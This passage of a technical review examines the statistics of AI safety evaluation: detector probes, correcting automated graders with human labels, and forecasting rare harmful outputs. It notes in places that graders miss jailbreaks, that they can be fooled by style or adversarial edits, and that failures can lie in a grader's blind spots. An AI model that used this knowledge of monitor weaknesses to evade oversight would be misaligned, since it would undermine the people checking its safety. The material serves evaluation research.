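Tyagi and Heimersheim used a language model to write enough new spam to double the number of positives. This raised sensitivity by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples did. Adding ten or twenty times as many artificial positives made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the language model's style.

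"Reliable" in the title is too strong for these results. The gains are averages over ten divisions of the data and over the five probe designs with the highest AUC. A developer gets one set of examples and has to choose a design before knowing which is best. The researchers also had plenty of positives for testing, whereas a developer with three known failures could train the same probe but couldn't check whether it worked well. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, so success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success with new kinds of misalignment.

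*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports how much F1 scores varied between training sets. The researchers drew four random subsets of their training data at each of four sizes, trained a model on each subset to recognise harmful prompts and responses, and measured its F1.

| Training examples | Mean F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
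| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

Scores varied most among models trained on 500 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.029 for prompts alone. But four models are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the first standard deviation in the table runs from 0.009 to 0.060.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used smaller training sets. Four language models wrote example conversations for three kinds of probe, which detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty trained each probe on 10 to 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random draws per size, and tested it on four to six real datasets. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four writing models, and the last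 column shows the dataset on which the probe did worst.

| Probe | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Worst dataset, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Following instructions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The differences between draws were small by comparison. Checkervarty gives a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 for the gain from one size to the next, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.01 to 0.02 between single draws. But all the draws for a probe came from the same 600 conversations, so two draws of 590 are almost identical. Like a closed interval in few-shot learning, this spread leaves out the variation from using a new set of conversations.

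The results in the first column are also better than a developer with ten labelled cases could expect, because Checkervarty used a separate labelled set to decide when to stop training. That set contained between 290 and 1,908 real cases, depending on the probe.

The three probes needed different amounts of data mainly because they differed in how well one kind of example could substitute for another. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test cases, the typical probe made half of its total improvement within about 7 to 11 examples for every concept. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind of conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for an instruction probe. Ten known failures might therefore be enough to train a useful detector if future failures resemble them. If all ten come from one type of incident, neither cross-validation nor resampling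 can show how well the detector will work on another type.

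## Can an automatic grader stretch a small set of human labels?

Developers also use programs like the detectors in the previous section to score their tests, because people can't read every output. An automatic grader, usually a language model with written instructions, labels thousands of outputs as failures or passes. People label a few of the same outputs, and developers use the disagreements to correct the grader's failure count.

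Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts. The grader flags 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the harmless answers unflagged (its specificity). The grader labels 10,000 answers, and both the grader and experts label another 200 drawn at random from the same source.

### Why the raw graded rate is biased

Let p be the true failure rate, S the grader's sensitivity and F its false-alarm rate, which is one minus its specificity. The share of answers that the grader flags is, on average:

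g = pS + (1 − p)F

In the example, real failures contribute 0.90% and false alarms 1.98%, so the raw graded rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. With 10,000 answers, the textbook confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 3.2%, which excludes the true rate. If a retrained chatbot failed half as often, the raw rate would fall only to 2.44%, so a 50% improvement would look like a 15% improvement.

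When failures are common enough that misses outnumber false alarms, the grader underestimates the failure rate instead of overestimating it. Misses and false alarms are equal when the true failure rate is F/(F + 1 − S), which is 16.7% here.

Three checks of real graders show how much the balance varies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automatic evaluators with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that process audio, made the same comparison on 500 responses, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used 270. The last two columns are calculated from the graders' error rates.

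| Grader check | Failures flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Raw rate if 1% truly fail | Bias changes direction at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 76.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 9% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 87% | about 13% | about 14% | about 50% |
| *SARSteer* | 98.4% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 89% |

The middle row differs from the published figures because *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* divides the grader's errors by all 270 responses. Its false negative rate of 9.6% is 26 misses out of 270. The other figures imply about 194 true failures, and dividing by those gives 13%. The published false positive rate of 3.7% is also too low, because it should be divided only by the responses that were not failures. The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable when most responses fail, as they did in this sample. But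 with the corrected error rates, the grader would overstate any failure rate below about 50%.

A grader's error rates also depend on what it grades. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs raised a safety grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited safety graders on 6,442 human-verified samples from typical adversarial tests. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, and they considerably overestimated how often attacks succeeded.

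### Correcting for the grader's error rates

If the tester knows S and F, solving the equation for p removes the bias:

p = (g − F)/(S − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example it gives (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2), or exactly 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model graders, estimating S and F from human labels. With N graded answers, and with n₁ failures and n₀ harmless answers among the human labels, the variance is approximately:

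[g(1 − g)/N + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/n₀ + p²S(1 − S)/n₁] / (S − F)²

A larger N shrinks only the first term. All the terms are divided by the square of S − F, so a weak grader increases the error from every source. This difference, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

A sample of 200 human labels contains two failures on average, and 13% of such samples contain none, which leaves the grader's sensitivity undefined. With two failures, the estimated sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the grader misses one of the two and the other figures are exactly right, the corrected failure rate is 1.8% instead of 1%.

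The false-alarm rate causes even more trouble, because the correction subtracts it from a number only slightly larger. The grader flags about four of the 198 harmless answers on average, but about one time in five it flags six or more, which makes the corrected failure rate negative. The corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the 200 human labels alone.

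Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary cases to each count before computing their interval, much like the Agresti-Coull method, and cut off any part outside 0 to 100%. They also show how to divide the human labels between failures and harmless answers to shorten the interval. This requires a supply of known failures, and it would barely help here because about 96% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate. With this grader, the corrected rate is more precise than the human labels alone only if the true failure rate is above roughly 3%.

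### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a different correction, which doesn't estimate S and F separately. The tester takes the raw graded rate on the large set and subtracts the grader's average error on the human-labelled set:

estimate = (share flagged among the N) − (share flagged among the n − share of failures among the n)

Suppose the experts find two failures in their 200 answers, and the grader flags both of them plus four harmless answers. The grader's failure rate on these answers is 3%, compared with the experts' 1%, so the estimate is corrected down by 2 points, 2.88% − 2% = 0.88%.

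Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance:

g(1 − g)/N + [(1 − p)F + p(1 − S) − (g − p)²]/n

Even with unlimited graded answers, the standard error in the example is 1.0 point, so this method too is worse than ignoring the grader. The human-only estimate depends on the number of failures in the sample, which is about two. The correction depends on the number of grader errors, which is about four, and each false alarm shifts it by half a point. For rare failures, basic prediction-powered inference helps only if the grader makes fewer mistakes than there are failures. At this sensitivity, its specificity would have to be above 99.1%.

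The original paper includes cases in which the method needed more labels to reach a conclusion than were needed without the predictor. With a deliberately weak predictor of deforestation, it needed 40 human labels instead of 35. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled cases, it needed 869 labels instead of 652.

### Giving the grader less weight

The remedy is to start from the human labels and let the grader adjust the result by a chosen weight λ:

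estimate = (share of failures among the n) + λ × (share flagged among the N − share flagged among the n)

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives basic prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, however biased the grader is. When N is much larger than n, the best weight is the share of flagged answers that are real failures minus the share of unflagged answers that are. In the example that is 31.2% − 0.1%, or about 0.31. The variance is then:

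p(1 − p)/n × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. The first factor is the variance from human labels alone, so with the best weight the grader can't make the estimate worse. In the example, r² is 0.27, which lowers the standard error from 0.70 to 0.60 points.

The weight also limits the error from an unlucky sample. If the grader had flagged seven harmless answers among the 200 instead of four, basic prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of −0.6%, and the weighted version would give 0.5%.

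The table shows what a grader with higher specificity would achieve with 200 human labels, assuming a true failure rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and an unlimited number of automatically graded answers.

| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, human labels alone | 0.70 points | 0.70 points | 0.70 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
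| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| With the best weight | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Human labels needed for the same precision without a grader | 276 | 347 | 755 |

The grader with 98% specificity would make 200 human labels as informative as about 900 if half of all answers were failures, but it makes them only as informative as 276 when failures are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the corresponding formulas for planning a test, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the grader's verdicts carry no information.

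The best weight is unknown, however, and must be estimated from 200 labels that include only about six flagged answers. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, studied this problem with more than 50,000 language model answers that people had labelled as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew small labelled sets and 1,000 unlabelled answers. The weighted method beat human labels alone across all the models together, but for some individual models its average error was up to 20% larger. They trace the larger errors to graders whose verdicts vary little, and a grader that flags 3% of answers is one of these.

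The proposed remedy is ridge regression, which pulls the estimated weight towards zero. On the data where the ordinary weighted method did worst, ridge regression was about 10% more accurate than human labels alone. A tester could also take the weight from an earlier test. It needn't be exact, since in the example any weight between 0 and about 0.62 is better than ignoring the grader.

### Results with real and simulated graders

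Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels. Intervals around the raw graded rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. But the simulation always split the 200 labels evenly between correct and incorrect answers, which is hard for a tester to do when failures are rare.

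They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the human votes alone. One of the graders was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the Rogan-Gladen correction has a higher variance than basic prediction-powered inference, which has at least as high a variance as the weighted version. For yes-or-no labels, the best weight gives the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach without further assumptions. In their simulations, the weighted intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic ones. The simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%, so they don't cover rare failures.

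On three pairs of Chatbot Arena models, with 41 to 49 human labels per pair, the weighted 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The paper doesn't compare these widths with those from the human labels alone. The human labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the normal approximation, so the graders probably saved no human work in this experiment.

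Adding outside knowledge about the grader can get more out of the same labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood fit, which looks for the failure rate that best explains all the labels within set limits. The result depends on those limits being right.

### Labels from another test or another model

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen, despite its wider intervals, because it can use human labels from a different mix of cases. Suppose the tester calibrates the grader on a stored collection in which half the answers are failures. The grader flags 46% of those answers, so it appears to understate the failure rate by 4 points. Basic prediction-powered inference would add those 4 points to the raw 2.88% and give 6.9%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%, because S and F are the same in both sets.

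But the argument assumes that the grader's error rates carry over from one chatbot to another, and the style effects that Eiras and colleagues found make that doubtful. Suppose two chatbots each fail 1% of the time, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the first one's harmless answers and 3% of the second's, because the second discusses dangerous topics at length while refusing. Correcting the second chatbot's score with the first's error rates would give a failure rate of 2.1%, more than double the true rate. Human reviewers of the grader in *SARSteer* found false alarms of this kind, where it had flagged responses for their topic rather than their content.

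*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions from a multi-subject exam with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the correction amplified this mismatch.

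The weighted method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises developers to publish J for each model, with an interval, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models. That check isn't sufficient, because in mathematics the shared correction showed a significant gap even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were compatible with zero.

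A developer can avoid most of this by having humans label a random sample of the answers under test, drawn separately for each model. Prediction-powered inference with a fixed weight then gives an unbiased estimate, whatever errors the grader makes.

### Which answers should people label?

Experts can also use the grader's verdicts to decide where to look for rare failures. The grader flags about 288 of the 10,000 answers, and 90 of those are real failures. The 9,712 answers it doesn't flag contain about ten more failures.

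Stratified sampling draws separately from the flagged and unflagged answers. The experts find the failure rate in each group, and the tester weights those rates by the groups' shares of all answers, here 2.88% and 97.12%. Without the weights, a sample of 60 flagged and 140 unflagged answers would suggest a failure rate of about 9%.

| Flagged answers labelled | Unflagged answers labelled | Standard error |
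|---|---|---|
| 6 | 194 | 0.59 points |
| 60 | 140 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.99 |

The first row keeps the natural proportions and is about as precise as the best grader weight, because both methods use the same information. The second row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This makes 200 labels as informative as about 1,000 random ones. But in the last row, the experts label so few unflagged answers that the estimate is less precise than one from random sampling without a grader.

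Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same pattern in existing human labels. They divided outputs into ten groups by the grader's score and labelled a quarter of them, sampling each group in proportion to its size. Compared with sampling without the groups, this at least halved the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) for more than half of 19 question-answering systems. After grouping, even the best possible linear correction with the grader's scores would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

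Unequal allocation was riskier. Using the grader's confidence to decide how many answers people should label in each group cut the mean squared error by up to 50% for some systems but raised it by up to 72% for others. In the worst case, the grader rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly good, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

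Active testing goes further and uses the labels so far to choose each new batch. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) develops a version for very rare outcomes. It changes each case's chance of being labelled as evidence arrives and corrects the estimate for those chances, so a case with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts 50 times. Early labels can lead such a method to choose later cases poorly, and using them to guide selection complicates the error bar. When Liu and colleagues let a first round of labels set the allocation for a second, ordinary 95% intervals from the pooled labels covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For a small labelling budget, they recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups.

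### Failures that the grader never flags

The 0.31 points in the table don't show how much the estimate depends on whether any of the 140 unflagged answers is a failure. In 87% of tests, none is, and the estimate is about 0.9%, with a textbook interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.2%, as if the grader never missed a failure. In the other 13%, each failure among the unflagged answers adds 0.7 points, because it stands for about 69 answers that nobody checked.

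The experts read 140 unflagged answers and found no failures, so the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate among such answers is 2.1%. The chatbot's overall failure rate could therefore be about 3%, not 0.9%. To show that unflagged failures make up less than 0.1% of all answers, the experts would need to read about 2,900 unflagged answers without finding a failure, almost as many as they would need without a grader.

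This gets worse if the grader never recognises some forms of dangerous instructions. Suppose another 1% of answers contain instructions of this kind. Experts who check only flagged answers will never see them, even if the grader labels a million answers, and will still estimate 0.9% when the true rate is 2%. Experts who label 200 random answers have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of these missed answers.

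Combining graders doesn't necessarily remove a blind spot, since the system that missed a third of the biology jailbreaks already used three evaluators. An attacker can also create one. Eiras and colleagues found that adversarial changes to a model's outputs could make some graders pass every harmful one. Every unflagged answer therefore needs some chance of human review, and the tester should publish how many of them people read. (Failures that don't occur anywhere in the graded set need other methods, which the next section covers.)

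### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections estimate the failure rate that the human labellers would report, which is the true rate only if the labellers make no mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. But in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, two safety experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

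If an expert catches every failure but wrongly marks one in 200 harmless answers as a failure, a true failure rate of 1% will be measured as about 1.5%, and grading more answers will not correct the error. A second expert can check every answer the first marked as a failure, since there are only a few, but should also check a random sample of the passes.

Rechecking only the cases where the person and the grader disagreed is less informative. *AI Security Leaderboard* did this without showing the labellers the earlier verdicts, which reduces the pressure to side with either one. But this kind of recheck can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, and it does not catch failures that both the person and the grader missed.

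## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

A grader can count only the failures in the outputs it grades, and some failures are too rare to appear in any practical test. A test of 10,000 prompts will almost always find no failures, whether a chatbot fails once in a million prompts or once in a billion, so the result barely helps the tester tell these rates apart. For a service that answers 10 million prompts a day, one failure in a million means ten a day, while one in a billion means one every 100 days.

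Measuring a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million prompts. Researchers have tried to avoid running that many by using other information in place of the missing failures, such as how likely each prompt is to produce a failure on another try, or how close the model came to failing. They also need an assumption about how the cases they can observe relate to the ones they can't.

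### Elicitation probability

A model may answer a query safely once and dangerously the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour each time the model is sampled. Even if 1,000 test queries produce no failures, their elicitation probabilities can all differ, and the highest ones contain information about untested queries.

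If a deployed model receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, a developer might want to know any of three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the largest of the n probabilities
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

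Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To forecast these quantities, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score can take any value from minus infinity to infinity, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back to a valid probability. The forecast itself comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of scores above ψ is

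S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its position and spread. At high scores, e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and S(ψ) is almost equal to it. Taking logarithms gives ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to scores that the test didn't reach.

Jones and colleagues give only a suggestive reason for choosing the Gumbel distribution over the other two types. They argue by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern.

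### A worked forecast

Suppose a chatbot that should always answer in English occasionally replies in French. A developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries, and the ten highest are 0.100%, 0.054%, 0.036%, 0.027%, 0.021%, 0.018%, 0.015%, 0.013%, 0.011% and 0.010%. (These numbers are invented and lie unusually close to a line.)

The highest value marks the top 1 in 1,000 queries, so its S is 0.001. The second highest has an S of 0.002, and so on up to 0.010. After converting the probabilities to scores, ordinary least squares gives the line

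ln S = −7.98ψ − 22.33

The worst of 100,000 queries should have S of about 1/100,000, where ln S is −11.51. Solving for the score gives ψ = −1.36, and converting that to a probability gives p = exp(−e^1.36), or about 2.1%. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to get a French reply about once in 50 tries, although no query in the test got one more than once in 1,000.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of queries and for two other values of the highest probability in the test. The other nine probabilities stay the same.

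| Highest value in the test | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 100,000 | Worst of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.38% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.10% | 0.57% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.20% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 13% |

So one query can change the forecast for 100,000 queries almost fourfold. The other 990 queries affect the line only by showing that the ten are the top 1%.

The same numbers give a rough lower limit on aggregate risk. The ten highest probabilities average 0.03%, and 100,000 similar queries would include about 1,000 from this top 1%. There is a 26% chance that at least one of those 1,000 would get a French reply, not counting the rarer and riskier queries that the test missed.

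### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the true worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training.

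Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores was less accurate. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

The average error was still large. On a logarithmic scale it was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the normal fit. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests helped the line much more than they helped the normal fit:

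| Queries in the test | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | factor of about 105 | factor of about 260 |
| 1,000 | factor of about 22 | factor of about 210 |

With 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the set, which may not be extreme enough for the straight line to hold. The forecast also depends on which queries happen to be in the test set. When Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error on the logarithmic scale, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

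Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked every answer for a key term. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in three quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

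The forecasts also assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. In the French example, if risky queries were ten times as common in real use as in the test, the worst of 100,000 real queries would be as risky as the worst of a million test queries, raising the forecast from 2.1% to 5.5%. A kind of query that the test didn't contain could have any elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues didn't test their method under such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

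### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The ten highest probabilities in the French example are all 0.1% or less, so measuring them by repeated sampling would take tens of thousands of answers per query. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that produces the unwanted behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration. If h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

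(1/k) × Σ h(answer) × P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)

Suppose the original chatbot replies to a query in French once in 100,000 tries, and an altered version does so in 20% of tries. If the alteration makes every French reply exactly 20,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/20,000 of a failure. A sample of 500 answers from the altered version contains about 100 French replies, which gives an estimate of 100/20,000/500, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is 9% of the rate. Sampling the original chatbot directly would take about 12.5 million answers to reach the same precision.

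The method is unreliable when the altered model doesn't make some kinds of failure more likely. Suppose half of the original chatbot's French replies are poems, and the altered version writes French poems no more often than the original. In 399 tests out of 400, the 500 answers will include no French poem, and the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error bar. In the remaining test, a single poem will raise the estimate to about 200 times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many tests, so the method is unbiased, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

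Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete answers from five small open models. They first showed that repeated sampling can reveal failures that a single answer per request misses. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Llama also looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

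Angell and colleagues' importance sampling estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But the direct estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 answers per request, so a direct estimate of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single failure, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in direct sampling, so the comparison can't confirm their much lower estimates, some below one in a billion.

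They then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast worst-query risk. They randomly split the 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment set (70%). If a share F of test queries have a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

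Importance sampling has since reached much lower probabilities in a more artificial setting. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used an altered model that they could train without any examples of the rare event. They tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, defined by whether particular tokens appear in the output, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even after counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate in the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

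Another method starts with one output and changes it step by step, favouring changes that bring it closer to the event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with Markov chain sampling, a kind of guided random walk. Yang and colleagues report that the method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, which they attribute to the small steps of the walk.

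### Rare outputs from random inputs

Failures can also be rare because few inputs trigger them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always choose the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. The task, which the paper calls low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model's output has some property when the inputs come from a precisely defined source, even if the property is too rare to observe by sampling.

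Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers, far fewer than any modern chatbot. The inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs from each source. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per source with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the events even once.

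Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. One samples a token more often at each position the more that token raises the target's score on average. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the internal numbers that the model computes, and don't need to find an input that triggers the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap should close. The more elaborate one splits each set of activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then recombine the 65,000 real sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and its estimate is the share that would produce the target. If an event needs two conditions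 at once, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the method can estimate their joint probability of 1 in 100 million from samples in which the conditions occur separately.

The table converts the published errors into typical factors by which the estimates missed the true probability.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 |
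| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

Even the best method for the four-layer model was typically wrong by a factor of five, and these figures overstate the accuracy of all the methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens from the same source, which someone estimating the probability of a real rare failure wouldn't have. Extra samples stopped helping the recombination method before it became as accurate as importance sampling, because the two parts it recombines aren't really independent.

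Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because searching for inputs can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to an input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy if all codes are about equally likely. Similarly, a model might misbehave only after a signal that no tester could guess.

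### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that shows how close each case is to the event. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of the score, ending at the level that defines the event, then

P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × …

A tester might begin with 1,000 random cases and set L₁ so that 100 of them reach it. The tester replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100, then makes small random changes so that the copies differ, rejecting any change that takes a case below L₁. The tester sets L₂ so that 100 of the new cases reach it, and continues in the same way. After nine levels, each with a 10% chance, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If the random changes were thorough enough to make the copies independent, the standard error would be about 28%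 of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion cases to match that precision.

Small random changes are easy to make to a photograph but hard to make to text, where changing one word can change the whole meaning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to a model's activations. The method tracks the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. It keeps the changed activations plausible by using a probability distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

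The result can be wrong if the fitted distribution doesn't match the real activations far from their average, which is where the method uses it. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, and they present the method as a diagnostic tool that can't certify a model as safe.

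### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. Splitting was more accurate than recombining activations by one measure but less accurate by another, because the measures treat underestimates differently.

Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats an estimate that is ten times too low the same as one that is ten times too high. Wu and Hilton mainly used Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

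p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table compares two hypothetical methods.

| Imaginary method | Squared error (powers of ten) | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half the estimates 8 times too low, half 8 times too high | 0.82 | 3.06 |
| Every estimate 10 times too high | 1.00 | 1.40 |

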